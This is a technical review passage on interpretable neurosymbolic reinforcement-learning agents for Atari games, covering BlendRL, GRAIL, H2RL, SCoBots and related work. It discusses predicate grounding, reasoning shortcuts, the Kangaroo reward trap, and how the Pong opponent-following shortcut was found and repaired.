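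Even the paper's account of which part does what is uncertain. In an appendix, Shindo and colleagues write that the logic part mainly carried out reactive actions, such as firing, over 10,000 steps of Seaquest. But none of the printed rules has firing as its head, so Shindo and colleagues may have mistakenly swapped the two parts in this description.

BlendRL can also produce explanations in English, but these need more caution than the maps. A language model receives a description of the game, a few facts from the logic policy and the action taken, and then writes a reason for the action. The printed prompts include neither β nor the network's output. If the network moved the kangaroo right to reach a monkey and a ladder was also on the right, the language model could give the ladder as the reason, and its explanation would sound just as convincing as a correct one.

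The blending rules do offer a simple place to attempt a repair. To make the submarine surface when it runs out of air, a person could raise the weight for low oxygen from 0.02 to 1. But with a shark close by, the logic policy would then have a value of 1 and the network 0.98, so β would be about one half under either formula, and the network would still choose about half of the actions. In the rigid version, the same edit would give the logic policy full control, but a slightly less certain oxygen reading would return control to the network.

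## GRAIL: when the agent learns what its predicates mean

NUDGE and BlendRL rely on hand-written predicate functions, and a bad one, such as BlendRL's for close enemies in Seaquest, can mislead anyone who reads the rules. The rule "go right if the player is left of the ladder" describes an agent's behaviour only if left_of_ladder is true when the reader would expect it to be. Symbol grounding is the problem of connecting symbols to the right situations. GRAIL (Shindo et al., 2026) keeps BlendRL's mixture of a logic policy and a neural policy but learns its predicate functions by playing.

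Even "left of" needs a different function in each game. In Kangaroo, a player to the left of a ladder has a reason to walk right only if they are on the ladder's floor. In Seaquest, the submarine can be left of a diver at any depth. In Skiing, where the player steers downhill between pairs of flags, "left of" depends on the player's position relative to the middle of the next pair.

### Reward and a rough guide

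Each predicate has its own small neural network, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. Its inputs are the horizontal and vertical distances between the player and the other object, divided by the width and height of the screen, and its output is a truth value between 0 and 1. Because the network receives only these distances, moving both objects by the same amount doesn't change the output.

Reward can train these networks, since gradients pass back through the rules to the truth values. To keep the meanings close to the predicates' names, Shindo and colleagues add a guide. They describe the game to a language model, either GPT-4o or Claude 4 Sonnet, which writes a short Python function for each predicate. During training, they compare the network's output v with the guide's output g at 49 × 49 = 2,401 evenly spaced positions. The loss at each position is

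−g ln v − (1 − g) ln(1 − v)

which is smallest when v equals g. Suppose the guide gives left_of a value of 0.95 at some position. A network that agrees has a loss of 0.20 there, while a network that has confused left with right and outputs 0.05 has a loss of 2.85.

GRAIL averages this loss over all positions and predicates and adds it to BlendRL's usual training loss:

L = L_BlendRL + c · (1 − f · p) · L_guide

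Here c sets the strength of the guidance, p is the fraction of training completed, and f determines how much the guidance fades. With f = 1 the guidance disappears by the end of training, and with f = 0 it stays constant.

Training all parts of the agent together would be circular, because the usefulness of a rule depends on what its predicates mean, and the predicates get their gradients only through the rules. Shindo and colleagues therefore train in two stages. For the first 10 million steps, they remove the enemies, switch off the neural policy, fix the rule weights and reward only the main goals, such as rescuing six divers. They then freeze the predicate functions, bring back the enemies, and train the neural policy and the blending rules from scratch for another 60 million steps. GRAIL is given the rules, the list of predicates and the program that finds the objects, rather than learning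 them.

### Scores with and without the guide

The table gives the average returns in the first stage, with standard deviations over three runs. Higher is better, including in Skiing, where all scores are negative.

| Predicate functions | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 3,683 ± 29 | 983 ± 93 | – |
| GPT-4o's guide, unchanged | 1,112 ± 40 | 783 ± 63 | −5,171 ± 124 |
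| Claude's guide, unchanged | 910 ± 63 | 559 ± 46 | −5,388 ± 60 |
| Learned without a guide | 1,280 ± 372 | 953 ± 14 | −5,086 ± 128 |
| Learned with GPT-4o's guide | 3,540 ± 131 | 874 ± 40 | −5,253 ± 95 |
| Learned with Claude's guide | 3,625 ± 36 | 981 ± 162 | −5,021 ± 22 |

In Kangaroo, the agent needed both reward and a guide to nearly match the expert functions. In Seaquest and Skiing, the unguided predicates scored almost as well as those learned with Claude's guide and better than those learned with GPT-4o's. Shindo and colleagues tried four strengths of guidance and reported the best, which gave the guided agents a small advantage. That could matter in Seaquest and Skiing, where the differences are small, but it can't explain the gap in Kangaroo.

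A developer can't tell from the similar scores whether the guided and unguided predicates had similar meanings. Shindo and colleagues don't report the meanings that the unguided agents learned, so those agents may have grounded "left of" correctly or found something else that worked.

Results in the full games were mixed. Guided by Claude, GRAIL had the highest return in Kangaroo, 8,155, but reached the joey only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 for BlendRL. In Seaquest, the version guided by GPT-4o rescued all six divers 1.05 times per episode, which BlendRL never did. The logic policy alone had made more than 20 rescues per episode in the first stage. Since the second stage kept the same predicates, the drop must come from the enemies, the neural policy or the way the agent divides control between the two policies.

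### Checking a predicate on a map

A predicate with two inputs can be drawn as a heat map. Shindo and colleagues fix one ladder's position, place the player at every point on the screen, and colour each point by the predicate's truth value. Someone who knows the game can check the map without reading code or network weights.

The maps show why the unchanged guides did badly in Kangaroo. GPT-4o's version of left_of_ladder is true across almost the whole width of a floor, but only in a very thin band. Claude's covers nearly the full height of the screen and cuts off sharply at a certain horizontal distance from the ladder. After training, GRAIL's maps have horizontal bands that match the floors. In Skiing, the map learned with Claude's guide extends diagonally above the flag, because the player has to start steering before reaching it.

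These are successes, but the predicates' names no longer fully describe what they mean. In Kangaroo, left_of_ladder has come to mean "to the left of the ladder and on the same floor". A person who reads only the rule would miss the second condition and expect the player to walk towards ladders on other floors, so the printed policy has to include the map.

In some runs, the predicates acquired the wrong meanings. The function for left_of_ladder was also true when the ladder was on another platform, and right_of_ladder had the same fault. The function for on_ladder favoured the top platform, even when the ladder was lower down. Shindo and colleagues suggest that the large reward for reaching the top caused this, and report that such errors typically occur when the guidance is too weak. The on_ladder function receives the player's distance from the ladder but not the player's height on the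 screen, so it must have learned something closer to "well above the ladder" than to "on the top floor". Someone reading the rule "go up if on the ladder" would have no reason to suspect either meaning.

The guide can't detect these errors automatically. A large difference between a predicate and the guide can mean either a useful correction or a mistake, such as confusing two platforms. In Kangaroo, the number of goals rose during training as the predicates moved away from the guide, in all the settings that Shindo and colleagues compared. Letting the guidance fade also made learning faster. This makes sense, because the guide was wrong about the floors and the agent had to correct it. A person has to look at the map to tell whether a difference is a correction or a mistake.

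In Seaquest, GRAIL's map for close_by_enemy is wider than the guide's, which suits enemies that cross the screen from side to side. Shindo and colleagues present this as adaptation to the game. However, their first stage contains no enemies, and they describe the predicates as frozen in the second, so it is unclear what experience could have taught the network this shape.

Maps also become less practical as a predicate gets more inputs. A predicate such as between(A,B,C) has four, because it depends on the horizontal and vertical positions of B and C relative to A. At GRAIL's resolution, a complete check would need 2,401 maps with 2,401 points each, or about 5.8 million values. A predicate that uses one object's position and its horizontal and vertical speed would need just as many. A person could look at a selection of maps but might miss an error that appears only in the others. Shindo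 and colleagues propose building "between" from left_of and right_of with logical operators, which would leave a reader with two simple maps and a short definition to check.

### When several meanings fit the same rules

GRAIL's errors are examples of a more general problem called reasoning shortcuts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers in which a neural network recognizes concepts in an image and fixed rules turn these into a label. In a reasoning shortcut, the system fits the labels as well as possible, but its concepts have the wrong meanings.

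A small example shows how "left" and "right" can change places without any loss of reward. Suppose an agent should jump whenever there is an enemy on either side:

```
jump :- left_of(enemy,player).
jump :- right_of(enemy,player).
```

There is at most one enemy. The table shows three of the meanings that training could give to the two predicates.

| Situation | Intended meaning | Swapped | "Left" means "any enemy" | Action |
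|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy on the left | left | right | left | jump |
| Enemy on the right | right | left | left | jump |
| No enemy | neither | neither | neither | no jump |

The agent acts identically in all three cases, so it earns the same reward and there is no gradient toward the intended meaning. More experience wouldn't help, because the table already covers every situation.

Marconato and colleagues give a formula for counting the alternatives. Let g be the true situation, let α be a function that assigns truth values to the predicates in each situation, and let β be the output of the rules. The number of meanings that fit is the number of functions α for which

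β(α(g)) = β(g) for every situation g in the training data

In the example, when an enemy is on either side, at least one of the two predicates must be true, so three of the four truth-value combinations are allowed for each side. When there is no enemy, both must be false. That makes 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 possible assignments, eight of which are shortcuts.

Now suppose that the agent has to run away instead:

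```
right :- left_of(enemy,player).
left  :- right_of(enemy,player).
```

Only the intended assignment fits these rules, because swapping left and right would send the agent into the enemy. GRAIL's rules for walking to a ladder have the same form, and their weights stay fixed while the agent learns the predicates. A complete swap would therefore reduce reward, although Shindo and colleagues use it as their example of what the guide prevents. The mistakes they found can leave the agent's behavior unchanged under these rules. For example, wrongly including a ladder on another floor doesn't change the player's move if that ladder lies in the same direction as the correct one.

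The swap becomes harmless again if training can also choose the rules. An agent with swapped predicates and the rule "go right if the enemy is on the right" behaves exactly like the intended agent. Its printed policy would appear to send it towards enemies, and a person who tried to correct the rule would make the agent actually do that. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call this a joint reasoning shortcut and warn that such shortcuts can vastly outnumber ordinary ones.

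Softening the rules with smooth arithmetic doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), it usually preserves the solutions that fit the labels, including the unintended ones.

Shortcuts can stay hidden until someone reuses a predicate. Marconato and colleagues' 2023 paper describes a self-driving car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. Since both lead to the same action, the car can classify pedestrians as red lights and still drive correctly. If engineers then put the same network in an ambulance and add a rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency, it will drive at pedestrians. The new rule is reasonable, and the engineers could not foresee the problem from the old rules. A formal proof that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true would not help either, because the network might never apply that predicate to a pedestrian.

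The same thing can happen in reinforcement learning. In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) describe an agent that sees only images and has to visit a pickaxe, a door and a lava cell in any order. It knows the structure of the task but has to learn what the symbols refer to. It can assign the three names to the three items in six ways without affecting the task. The symbols for a gem and an empty cell play no part in the task, so the agent can label each of those two cells with either symbol, which gives four more options. Of the 6 × 4 = 24 assignments that fit, only one is intended. Umili and colleagues call the unintended ones unremovable shortcuts because they depend on the task and not on the amount of data, and they provide an algorithm that finds such shortcuts about a thousand times faster than earlier techniques. The shortcuts don't reduce the agent's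 performance in a single task, but they can cause problems when it uses its symbols in another one.

### Remedies

How often training ends in a shortcut depends on the network. In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of system on the sum of two handwritten digits, using every possible pair of digits. Among the runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly, between 83% and 100% learned a shortcut. When the network had to read each digit separately, none did. GRAIL has a similar restriction, since each predicate takes as input only one object's position relative to the player. This prevents some mix-ups between objects, but training can still swap two predicates that take the same object as input.

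Reading the digits separately was no longer enough when the training data included only 16 of the 100 pairs. The systems still had F1 scores between 85 and 99 out of 100 on the sums, but below 1 on the digits. In another experiment with only a few digit pairs, asking for both the sum and the product raised the score on the digits to between 98 and 100. The equivalent for an agent would be using the same predicate in several rules or levels, so that a meaning that works by luck in one fails in another. In the example above, running away from enemies makes such a meaning fail.

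People can also label the meanings directly, but this takes a lot of work if every combination of concepts needs labels. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reduces the work by comparing each input with a few labelled examples of each concept, and its analysis shows far fewer possible shortcuts if examples of the same concept form clusters inside the network. GRAIL's guide applies the same idea with less work but less reliably, since the language model in effect labels 2,401 positions for each predicate, some of them wrongly. A person could correct the most important labels, such as those for positions on a neighbouring floor, without writing a complete function.

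Another option is to add constraints, for instance that an object can't be both left and right of the player. In the jumping example, this reduces the nine possible assignments to four, but the swap is still among them. A network can also satisfy constraints in useless ways. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that it can satisfy "if P, then Q" by always making P false, without learning Q.

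Developers can look for some of these problems before training. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, check whether swapping two meanings would still satisfy all the constraints. If it would, the task allows a shortcut. A task that rules out every such swap may still allow a shortcut in which three meanings rotate. Takemura and colleagues also give a procedure that adds constraints until only the intended meaning is left. They prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so a full check may be impractical for large sets of predicates.

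The remedies have worked much less well on real images. On a set of driving scenes with 21 concepts, the 2023 system scored 71 out of 100 for actions and 39 for concepts. Training on labelled concepts raised the concept score to 61 but lowered the action score to 68. A 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues lists four remedies that researchers have tried on these scenes, including labels and example-based comparison, and none prevented every shortcut.

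A shortcut that can't be removed may still be detectable. The overview describes a method called bears, which trains 5 to 10 networks that all fit the labels and encourages them to use different meanings. Where the networks give a concept different meanings, the labels don't determine what it means. Developers could apply the same idea to GRAIL by training several agents without a guide and comparing their heat maps. Shindo and colleagues found similar maps across their three guided runs, but the shared guide may explain the similarity.

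## H2RL: rules used in training and removed before deployment

In BlendRL and GRAIL, the rules still help choose the finished agent's actions. In H2RL (Hybrid Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning), Ye and colleagues use rules only to guide the agent through a first stage of training. They then discard the logic, and a neural network continues training and plays without it. The rules are meant to keep the network from settling on a behaviour that earns points early but does not do the task.

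### The Kangaroo reward trap

In Kangaroo, for example, the player is supposed to climb to the joey but also earns points for punching monkeys. Agents that learn from the score tend to stay at the bottom and punch.

Researchers explain this in two ways. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) attribute this behavior to the reward, because they found that punching monkeys earns more in total than climbing to the joey. If so, even a perfect learner would punch, and the remedy is a different reward. After they added a reward based on the distance between mother and joey, their agents reached a level-completion score of 100%.

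Ye and colleagues argue instead that agents over-exploit the rewards they find early. If so, climbing might bring more reward in the long run, but the agent never climbs far enough to learn this. The remedy would be to get the agent up the ladders during training without changing the game's reward.

In *HackAtari* (2024), which introduces modified versions of Atari games, agents that learned to punch monkeys in the original game learned to reach the joey in a version without monkeys. This result fits both explanations, because removing the monkeys takes away a source of points and also makes the climb safer.

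### Skills, a manager and a gate

H2RL begins with skills, which are neural policies that each handle one part of a game. The game Kangaroo has five: one for climbing, one for dealing with enemies and three for avoiding coconuts. Domain experts chose the skills, wrote a reward for each, and modified the game so an agent could practise them separately. For example, the agent practises climbing without coconuts and earns 20 points for reaching certain positions.

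A logic manager then chooses among the skills. It uses the log-sum-exp reasoner, but its rule heads are skills instead of joystick actions. In Donkey Kong, the rule `climb(X) :- nothing_around(X)` selects the climbing skill when nothing is close to the player. Two other rules select the hammer skill when the level has a hammer and the jumping skill when a barrel is close.

A second set of rules, the gate, divides control between the manager and a new neural network, much as BlendRL's blending rules do. In Donkey Kong, the gate gives more control to the manager when nothing is nearby or the level has a hammer, and more to the network when a barrel is close. The manager's rule for jumping over barrels therefore applies exactly when the network has more control.

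If H2RL mixes the two action distributions as BlendRL does, the network learns little by copying the manager. The policy-gradient update for the network is multiplied by its share of the responsibility for the chosen action:

β · π_neural(a|s) / π(a|s)

If β is 0.5, and the manager's skill gives an action a probability of 0.9 while the network gives it 0.05, the mixture gives it 0.475. The network contributes 0.025 of that, or about a twentieth. The manager would help mainly by changing where the network practises. It takes the kangaroo to upper floors that the network would rarely reach alone, so the network can learn what earns points there. Ye and colleagues likewise describe exploration as a side effect of the structure.

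### Scores and floors

Ye and colleagues compared H2RL with agents that lack some of its parts. Success here means reaching the third floor in Kangaroo.

| Agent | Kangaroo score | Success rate | Donkey Kong score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 14,592 | 0 | 4,536 |
| PPO that also receives the list of objects | 14,247 | 0 | 4,268 |
| Neural manager choosing skills | 10,601 | 0 | 418 |
| Logic manager choosing skills | 2,238 | 0.3 | 905 |
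| H2RL, default version | 5,351 | 0.6 | 33,657 |

In Kangaroo, higher scores went with less progress. The three highest-scoring agents never reached the third floor, and Ye and colleagues describe them as trapped in attacking enemies. Giving PPO the list of objects did not help, so it wasn't failing for lack of information.

The comparison with the neural manager is more informative than the one with PPO. H2RL had an advantage over PPO because its skills had already been trained, and the published settings list 40 million training steps for skills and agents alike. The neural manager presumably had the same trained skills, including the one for climbing, but it never reached the third floor. This suggests that the rules for choosing skills helped beyond the extra training.

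The comparison does not show that logic was necessary. The experts had already built the idea that height should be rewarded into the climbing skill. The table also doesn't include an ordinary PPO agent with a bonus for approaching the joey, the remedy that worked for Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and their colleagues.

After further training without the logic, the final policy scored 131,842 in Kangaroo and 216,793 in Donkey Kong, where results varied widely (standard deviation 125,655). In Seaquest, the final policy scored 4,759, compared with 2,812 for the default version and 3,247 for PPO.

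The success rate of 0.6 is for the default version that scored 5,351 points. The comparison that includes the score of 131,842 has no success rates. Ye and colleagues report that pretrained versions of PPO and of two value-based methods consistently climbed, but they do not connect this to the score of 131,842. A policy that stayed in PPO's corner would have to earn nine times as many points there, so the final policy very probably does something else, but what it does cannot be determined from the score alone.

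Counting the floors this policy climbs would also help to explain the trap. If it earns its points by climbing, then climbing scores far more than punching, at least in this version of the game, which always stays on the first level. In that case PPO failed because it explored too little, and guidance would be enough to fix that. If the policy has instead found a better way to collect points without rescuing the joey, the reward is still at fault, and H2RL has made the agent more skilful at the same misbehaviour.

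### Other ways to teach with rules

Rules can also guide training through the reward. Dylan, the planner in *Learning from Less*, comes from the same research group as H2RL. Its test environment is DoorKey, a grid in which the agent has to fetch a key, open the matching door and walk to a goal. The only ordinary reward comes at the end. GPT-4o drafted rules for the planner, such as "a key opens a door of the same colour", and people checked and corrected them. Dylan uses the rules to plan a sequence of subgoals, then pays the agent

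max(λ − n/N, 0)

for reaching the next one, where n is the number of steps taken, N is the limit and λ sets the size of the reward. Subgoals reached out of order earn nothing. On a 16 × 16 grid, PPO did not converge without these payments and did converge with them, in averages over three runs.

A second version of Dylan also gives a reward at every step, based on how promising the available plans look. It subtracts a constant to keep this reward negative. If the reward were positive, an agent could earn more by wandering than by reaching the goal, much as an agent in Kangaroo can earn points without climbing.

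Another approach leaves the reward alone and makes the actions that the rules recommend more likely. Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took rules that earlier researchers had learned on a 5 × 5 DoorKey grid with one key and used them to train a deep Q-network on larger grids. When the agent explores, it gives recommended actions a weight of ρ and all others a weight of 1 − ρ. With five actions, one recommendation and ρ = 0.8, it tries the recommended action half the time, compared with a fifth of the time under uniform exploration. When it isn't exploring, it multiplies the estimated return of each action by

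1 + ε · w

where w is the action's weight and ε is the current exploration rate. As ε falls, so does the influence of the rules. On 8 × 8 grids with two or four keys, the agent earned more than twice the average return of an ordinary deep Q-network. It did worse when ρ was close to 1, because rules learned with one key are an imperfect guide to a grid with several.

*Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (Murari, Veronese and Meli, 2026) adapts the idea to PPO in two ways. H-PPO-Product multiplies the network's probability for each recommended action by a factor of up to 2, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. H-PPO-SymLoss adds a term to the training loss that uses the rules as a reference policy, without changing how actions are chosen. Both reduce the influence of the rules to zero during training. On a 16 × 16 DoorKey grid with four keys, only H-PPO-Product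 came close to the best possible return. H-PPO-SymLoss did better in the harder tasks of OfficeWorld, where an agent fetches coffee and mail or patrols rooms, but it struggled when the network first had to discover a long sequence of steps.

### Do the rules have to go?

Ye and colleagues say they remove the logic mainly because reasoning at every step slows an agent down and because purely symbolic agents are hard to apply to continuous actions, such as tilting a joystick by any amount.

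How much rule-checking speed matters depends on the game. In the experiments by Veronese and colleagues, checking the rules added 1.3% to 5% to training time. Those experiments used small grids and a few short rules, and the number of ground instances can grow quickly with more objects.

Rules that name individual actions are a poor fit for continuous actions, but a rule that names a skill can leave the exact movement to a network. Ye and colleagues' logic manager ran in a continuous version of Kangaroo, so continuous actions do not force developers to remove the rules. However, without the network beside it, the manager scored only 557, compared with 1,785 for PPO and 84,665 ± 49,767 for H2RL.

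Keeping some influence from the rules may improve performance. When Murari and colleagues reduced that influence but stopped short of zero, H-PPO-Product tended to be more stable and to finish with higher returns in the hardest tasks. The differences were limited, and the team kept zero as the standard setting.

### What the rules reveal about the finished agent

The manager's rules for Seaquest show what an inspector gains and loses. One of the seven selects the skill for getting air if oxygen is low, the submarine is carrying a diver and there is no enemy above it. Another tells the submarine to stay at its current depth:

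```
wait_in_lane(X) :- below_enemy(X), not_same_depth_diver(X).
```

Suppose the submarine is low on oxygen, with an enemy above it and no diver at its depth. The enemy blocks the rule for getting air, and of the seven rules, only the waiting rule printed above applies. The gate favours the logic manager whenever oxygen is low, so the manager selects the waiting skill. That skill was trained with unlimited oxygen and a 10-point penalty for moving up or down. Taken literally, the rules keep the submarine under water until its oxygen runs out.

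A careful reader can find this fault without running the game. The fault may also have contributed to the weak result in Seaquest, which Ye and colleagues suspect came from the design of the manager or its skills. They warn more generally that badly designed rules can teach an agent flawed behaviour that is "difficult for neural refinement to override".

But an inspector can't tell from the rules whether the finished agent has the fault. The network may have learned to wait under enemies, or later training may have corrected the habit. The finished H2RL agent is entirely neural, like a BlendRL agent with β fixed at 1, so the rules don't usefully limit what it does. They show how Ye and colleagues trained the agent, and an inspector can use them to choose situations to test, such as low oxygen with an enemy overhead.

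Removing the rules before deployment also makes the agent harder to correct. Deleting the condition about enemies from the rule for getting air has no effect on a network that has finished training. A developer would have to repeat the pretraining with the corrected rule, train the network again, and test whether the behaviour had changed. The same applies to agents trained with Dylan's rewards or with H-PPO. Veronese and colleagues write that their method improves interpretability and trustworthiness, but their experiments measure only returns and running time.

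One alternative is to extract new rules from the finished network. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) does this for small tasks, rewriting a trained neural policy as a short logic program that plays at least as well. The program can replace the network, so that its rules determine what the agent does. The paper lists scale as the method's first limitation, and Atari games are much larger than the tasks the method was built for.

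Developers can also keep the rules that choose skills. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) describes NEXUS, another system from the group behind H2RL, which keeps them. In Seaquest, a NEXUS agent surfaces if oxygen is low or all the divers are on board. Otherwise it fights if an enemy is close. If no enemy is close, it rescues a diver if one is available and fights if not. Surfacing takes priority even when an enemy is overhead, but a developer could change this order in the finished agent. NEXUS agents scored higher and rescued more divers than PPO agents in Seaquest, and climbed further than them in Kangaroo.

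Emunds and colleagues calculate that a decision in Seaquest takes an average of 3 condition checks with these NEXUS rules and 23.56 with a set of NUDGE rules. The comparison makes NEXUS look simpler than it is, because its rules choose only a skill, while NUDGE's choose a joystick action. A neural network carries out each skill, so a reader of the rules can tell which skill controls a submarine that is low on air, but has to watch the agent play to learn whether the submarine reaches the surface. Emunds and colleagues have not yet tested how well people understand the agents.

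## The Pong shortcut: finding and repairing a hidden fault

The best-documented case of debugging a readable game-playing agent involves Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The agent had learned to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Its developers noticed something odd in its policy, tested their suspicion and repaired the fault. Delfosse and colleagues describe the case in their 2024 paper on concept bottlenecks, which comes from the same university as NUDGE.

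A player scores a point whenever the opponent misses the ball, and the first to 21 points wins. An agent's return therefore lies between −21 and 21 (*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, 2026).

### Objects, relations and a decision tree

A concept bottleneck model first turns its input into concepts that people have named, then makes its decision from those concepts alone. Earlier models of this kind mostly classified images, using properties of single objects such as colour. An agent also needs the relations between objects, so Delfosse and colleagues added a stage for them and called the result Successive Concept Bottleneck agents, or SCoBots.

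A SCoBot starts from a list of objects with their positions, sizes and colours. The experiments supplied this list ready-made. Fixed functions then compute relations, such as the speed of the ball or the vertical distance between two objects. PPO trains a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 64 units, to choose actions from these numbers. Finally, a rule-extraction method converts the network into a decision tree. The team's poster, *Scobots Poster*, gives examples of the tests in such a tree:

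```
dist(ball, player).y > -3
dist(enemy, player).y > 24
```

The second test asks whether the vertical distance between the paddles is more than 24 pixels.

SCoBots do not use forward chaining. They have no rules with variables and no degrees of truth, and they compute each relation once instead of deriving facts from other facts. But their relation functions do the same job as NUDGE's predicate functions, and in both systems a person can see which named relations affect an action. A forward-chaining agent could learn the same shortcut. Suppose its candidate rules included these two:

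```
up :- above(enemy,player).
up :- above(ball,player).
```

If the opponent's paddle is nearly always level with the ball, both rules earn almost the same reward. Training may then not favor the second rule, and small random differences could determine which one gets the larger weight.

The bottleneck helps an inspector only if nothing bypasses it. Delfosse and colleagues mention a 2023 design for teams of agents that can include an extra layer, which passes unnamed information straight to the part that chooses actions. They left this layer out of SCoBots to keep the decisions understandable.

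### From one odd decision to a test

The first clue was the explanation for a single move, in which the path through the decision tree depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. This suggested that the agent was at least partly ignoring the ball.

Delfosse and colleagues then found that the opponent is programmed to follow the ball's height with a small delay. They let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996. If the ball's height is spread evenly over the 156 pixels that a paddle can cover, the opponent's position predicts it with a typical error of about 4 pixels. A paddle is 16 pixels tall, so an agent that copies the opponent can return most balls. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the opponent's paddle may even be a more reliable cue than the ball, because the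 ball sometimes flickers on the screen.

The correlation is probably weaker when a good agent plays, since the agent can score only when the opponent's paddle is in the wrong place. But the shortcut doesn't hurt its play then, because the ball is at the opponent's end and the agent has nothing to catch.

To test their suspicion, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing as before. This change should hardly affect a player that watches the ball. The SCoBot's score fell to the level of random play, as did those of two neural agents that learned from the screen image, a PPO agent and a deep Q-network. Researchers had been training deep networks on Pong since 2013, but according to Delfosse and colleagues, nobody had reported the problem before.

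This test shows that the agents depended on seeing the opponent, but not that they ignored the ball. The tests on the poster involve both objects. If a tree checks the ball in some branches and the opponent in others, a missing paddle could send it down the wrong branch and ruin a policy that also uses the ball. Putting the opponent's paddle at a misleading height would show more directly whether the agent follows the paddle or the ball.

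Importance maps like BlendRL's had not revealed the fault. For the neural agents, they highlighted both paddles and the ball, which looked sensible because a good player watches the ball and aims away from the opponent. The maps correctly showed that the opponent mattered, but they could not show that the agents were using the opponent's paddle to decide where to put their own.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks such maps over time for ten agents in each of three custom versions of Pong. The agents attended first to the displayed scores, then to the ball, then to the opponent's paddle and only late to their own, at about the time their play improved. A developer could learn from this that the opponent's paddle deserves a closer look, but would still need an experiment to find out how the agent uses it.

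### Removing the opponent from the input

The repair was to delete the opponent from the list of objects and train a new agent. The table gives average scores in Pong, where random play scores −20.7 and the human reference score is 14.6.

| Agent | Normal game | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Neural PPO | 16.4 | level of random play |
| SCoBot | 17.2 | level of random play |
| SCoBot without the opponent in its input | 17.5 | still able to play |

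The repaired agent was bound to pass the hidden-opponent test because it never receives the opponent's position. Hiding the opponent doesn't change its input, so its score should stay near 17.5. The score in the normal game is more informative, because it shows that the agent did not need to see the opponent to play well. Delfosse and colleagues also removed colours, several relations and two redundant actions, so the small gain over 17.2 can't be attributed to any one change. With standard deviations of nearly 2, the gain may also be due to chance.

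Deleting the whole object mattered because if only the distance between the paddles had been deleted, the network could have recalculated it from their positions. A developer who repairs a forward-chaining agent has to watch for the same problem, since an invented predicate can bring a deleted condition back under another name. In a hybrid such as BlendRL, the neural part would still receive the screen image, which shows the opponent.

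Unlike the predicate swap in NUDGE, this repair required new training, which took 5 hours and 42 minutes. A quicker repair might be to replace the opponent with the ball in every test of the finished tree. The tree would then no longer depend on the opponent, and because the opponent and the ball move together, it should behave much as before in the normal game. Delfosse and colleagues do not describe trying this.

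They found a second repair while working on a different problem. To score in Pong, the agent usually has to hit the ball with the outer 3 pixels of its paddle, so that the ball flies off at a sharp angle. An untrained agent does this about once every 2,230 steps, which gives it little reward to learn from. Adding a penalty for vertical distance from the ball reduced this to about once every 820 steps. Agents trained with the penalty also did not rely on the opponent, although it was still in their input.

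### The other faults in the study

In Skiing, the downhill game from the GRAIL experiments, the agent loses a few points at every step for the time taken. It receives a large reward for passing between the flags, but only at the end, so it is hard to learn which earlier moves earned that reward. The neural agent and the ordinary SCoBot both averaged −23,004, worse than the −17,098 of random play.

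Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the agent's position relative to the next flags, and the agent learned to stop between two flags and stay there. They then added a reward for downhill speed, and the score rose to −6,530. They describe this as reaching human scores, but the human reference score is −4,336. The agent closed about 83% of the gap between random and human play.

The other example was the Kangaroo reward trap. In both games, someone watching the agent play can see it stuck at the bottom of the screen or standing still between flags. The named relations helped with the repair, because the developers could write the new rewards using distances and speeds that the agent already computed. Pong was the only game where the readable policy revealed a fault that normal play had hidden.

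### Could altered games have found it alone?

Changing a game can expose this kind of fault even when the agent has no readable structure. Delfosse and colleagues cite an earlier case from CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, neural agents avoided it and ran to the end.

A 2025 evaluation applied the same idea to 17 Atari games, using modifications from *HackAtari*. Most of the changes made a game simpler or altered only its colours. The evaluators tested agents trained only on the original games, and had people play 15 of the games too. A PPO agent that learned from pixels lost at least 97% of its lead over random play in 9 of those 15 games, while people's average scores rose in 13 of the 15.

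The comparison with people is imperfect, because all 128 participants in the final data played the altered version last, after up to half an hour of practice. They could also adapt while they played, whereas the agents had stopped learning. But their practice can't explain why the agents did so badly in games that had become easier.

The table shows scores before and after five of the changes. The third column is for a neural network that receives a list of objects. The SCoBots receive a similar list plus relations.

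| Game and change | PPO, pixels | PPO, object list | SCoBots | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 18 → −15 | 19 → −20 | 16 → 17 | −15 → −12 |
| Boxing, player turned red | 99 → −1 | 87 → 87 | 51 → 51 | −3 → −1 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 | 18 → 36 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 293 → 0 | 293 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 13,525 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

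In the altered Pong, the opponent no longer follows the ball all the time. Four of the six agents that learned from pixels dropped from between 18 and 20 points to between −15 and −18. This drop alone would have shown a developer, without a decision tree, that these agents depended on the opponent's behaviour. But a lazy opponent also changes the course of the game, so the developer would still have needed a more specific test to find the fault, such as hiding the opponent, which changes only what the agent sees.

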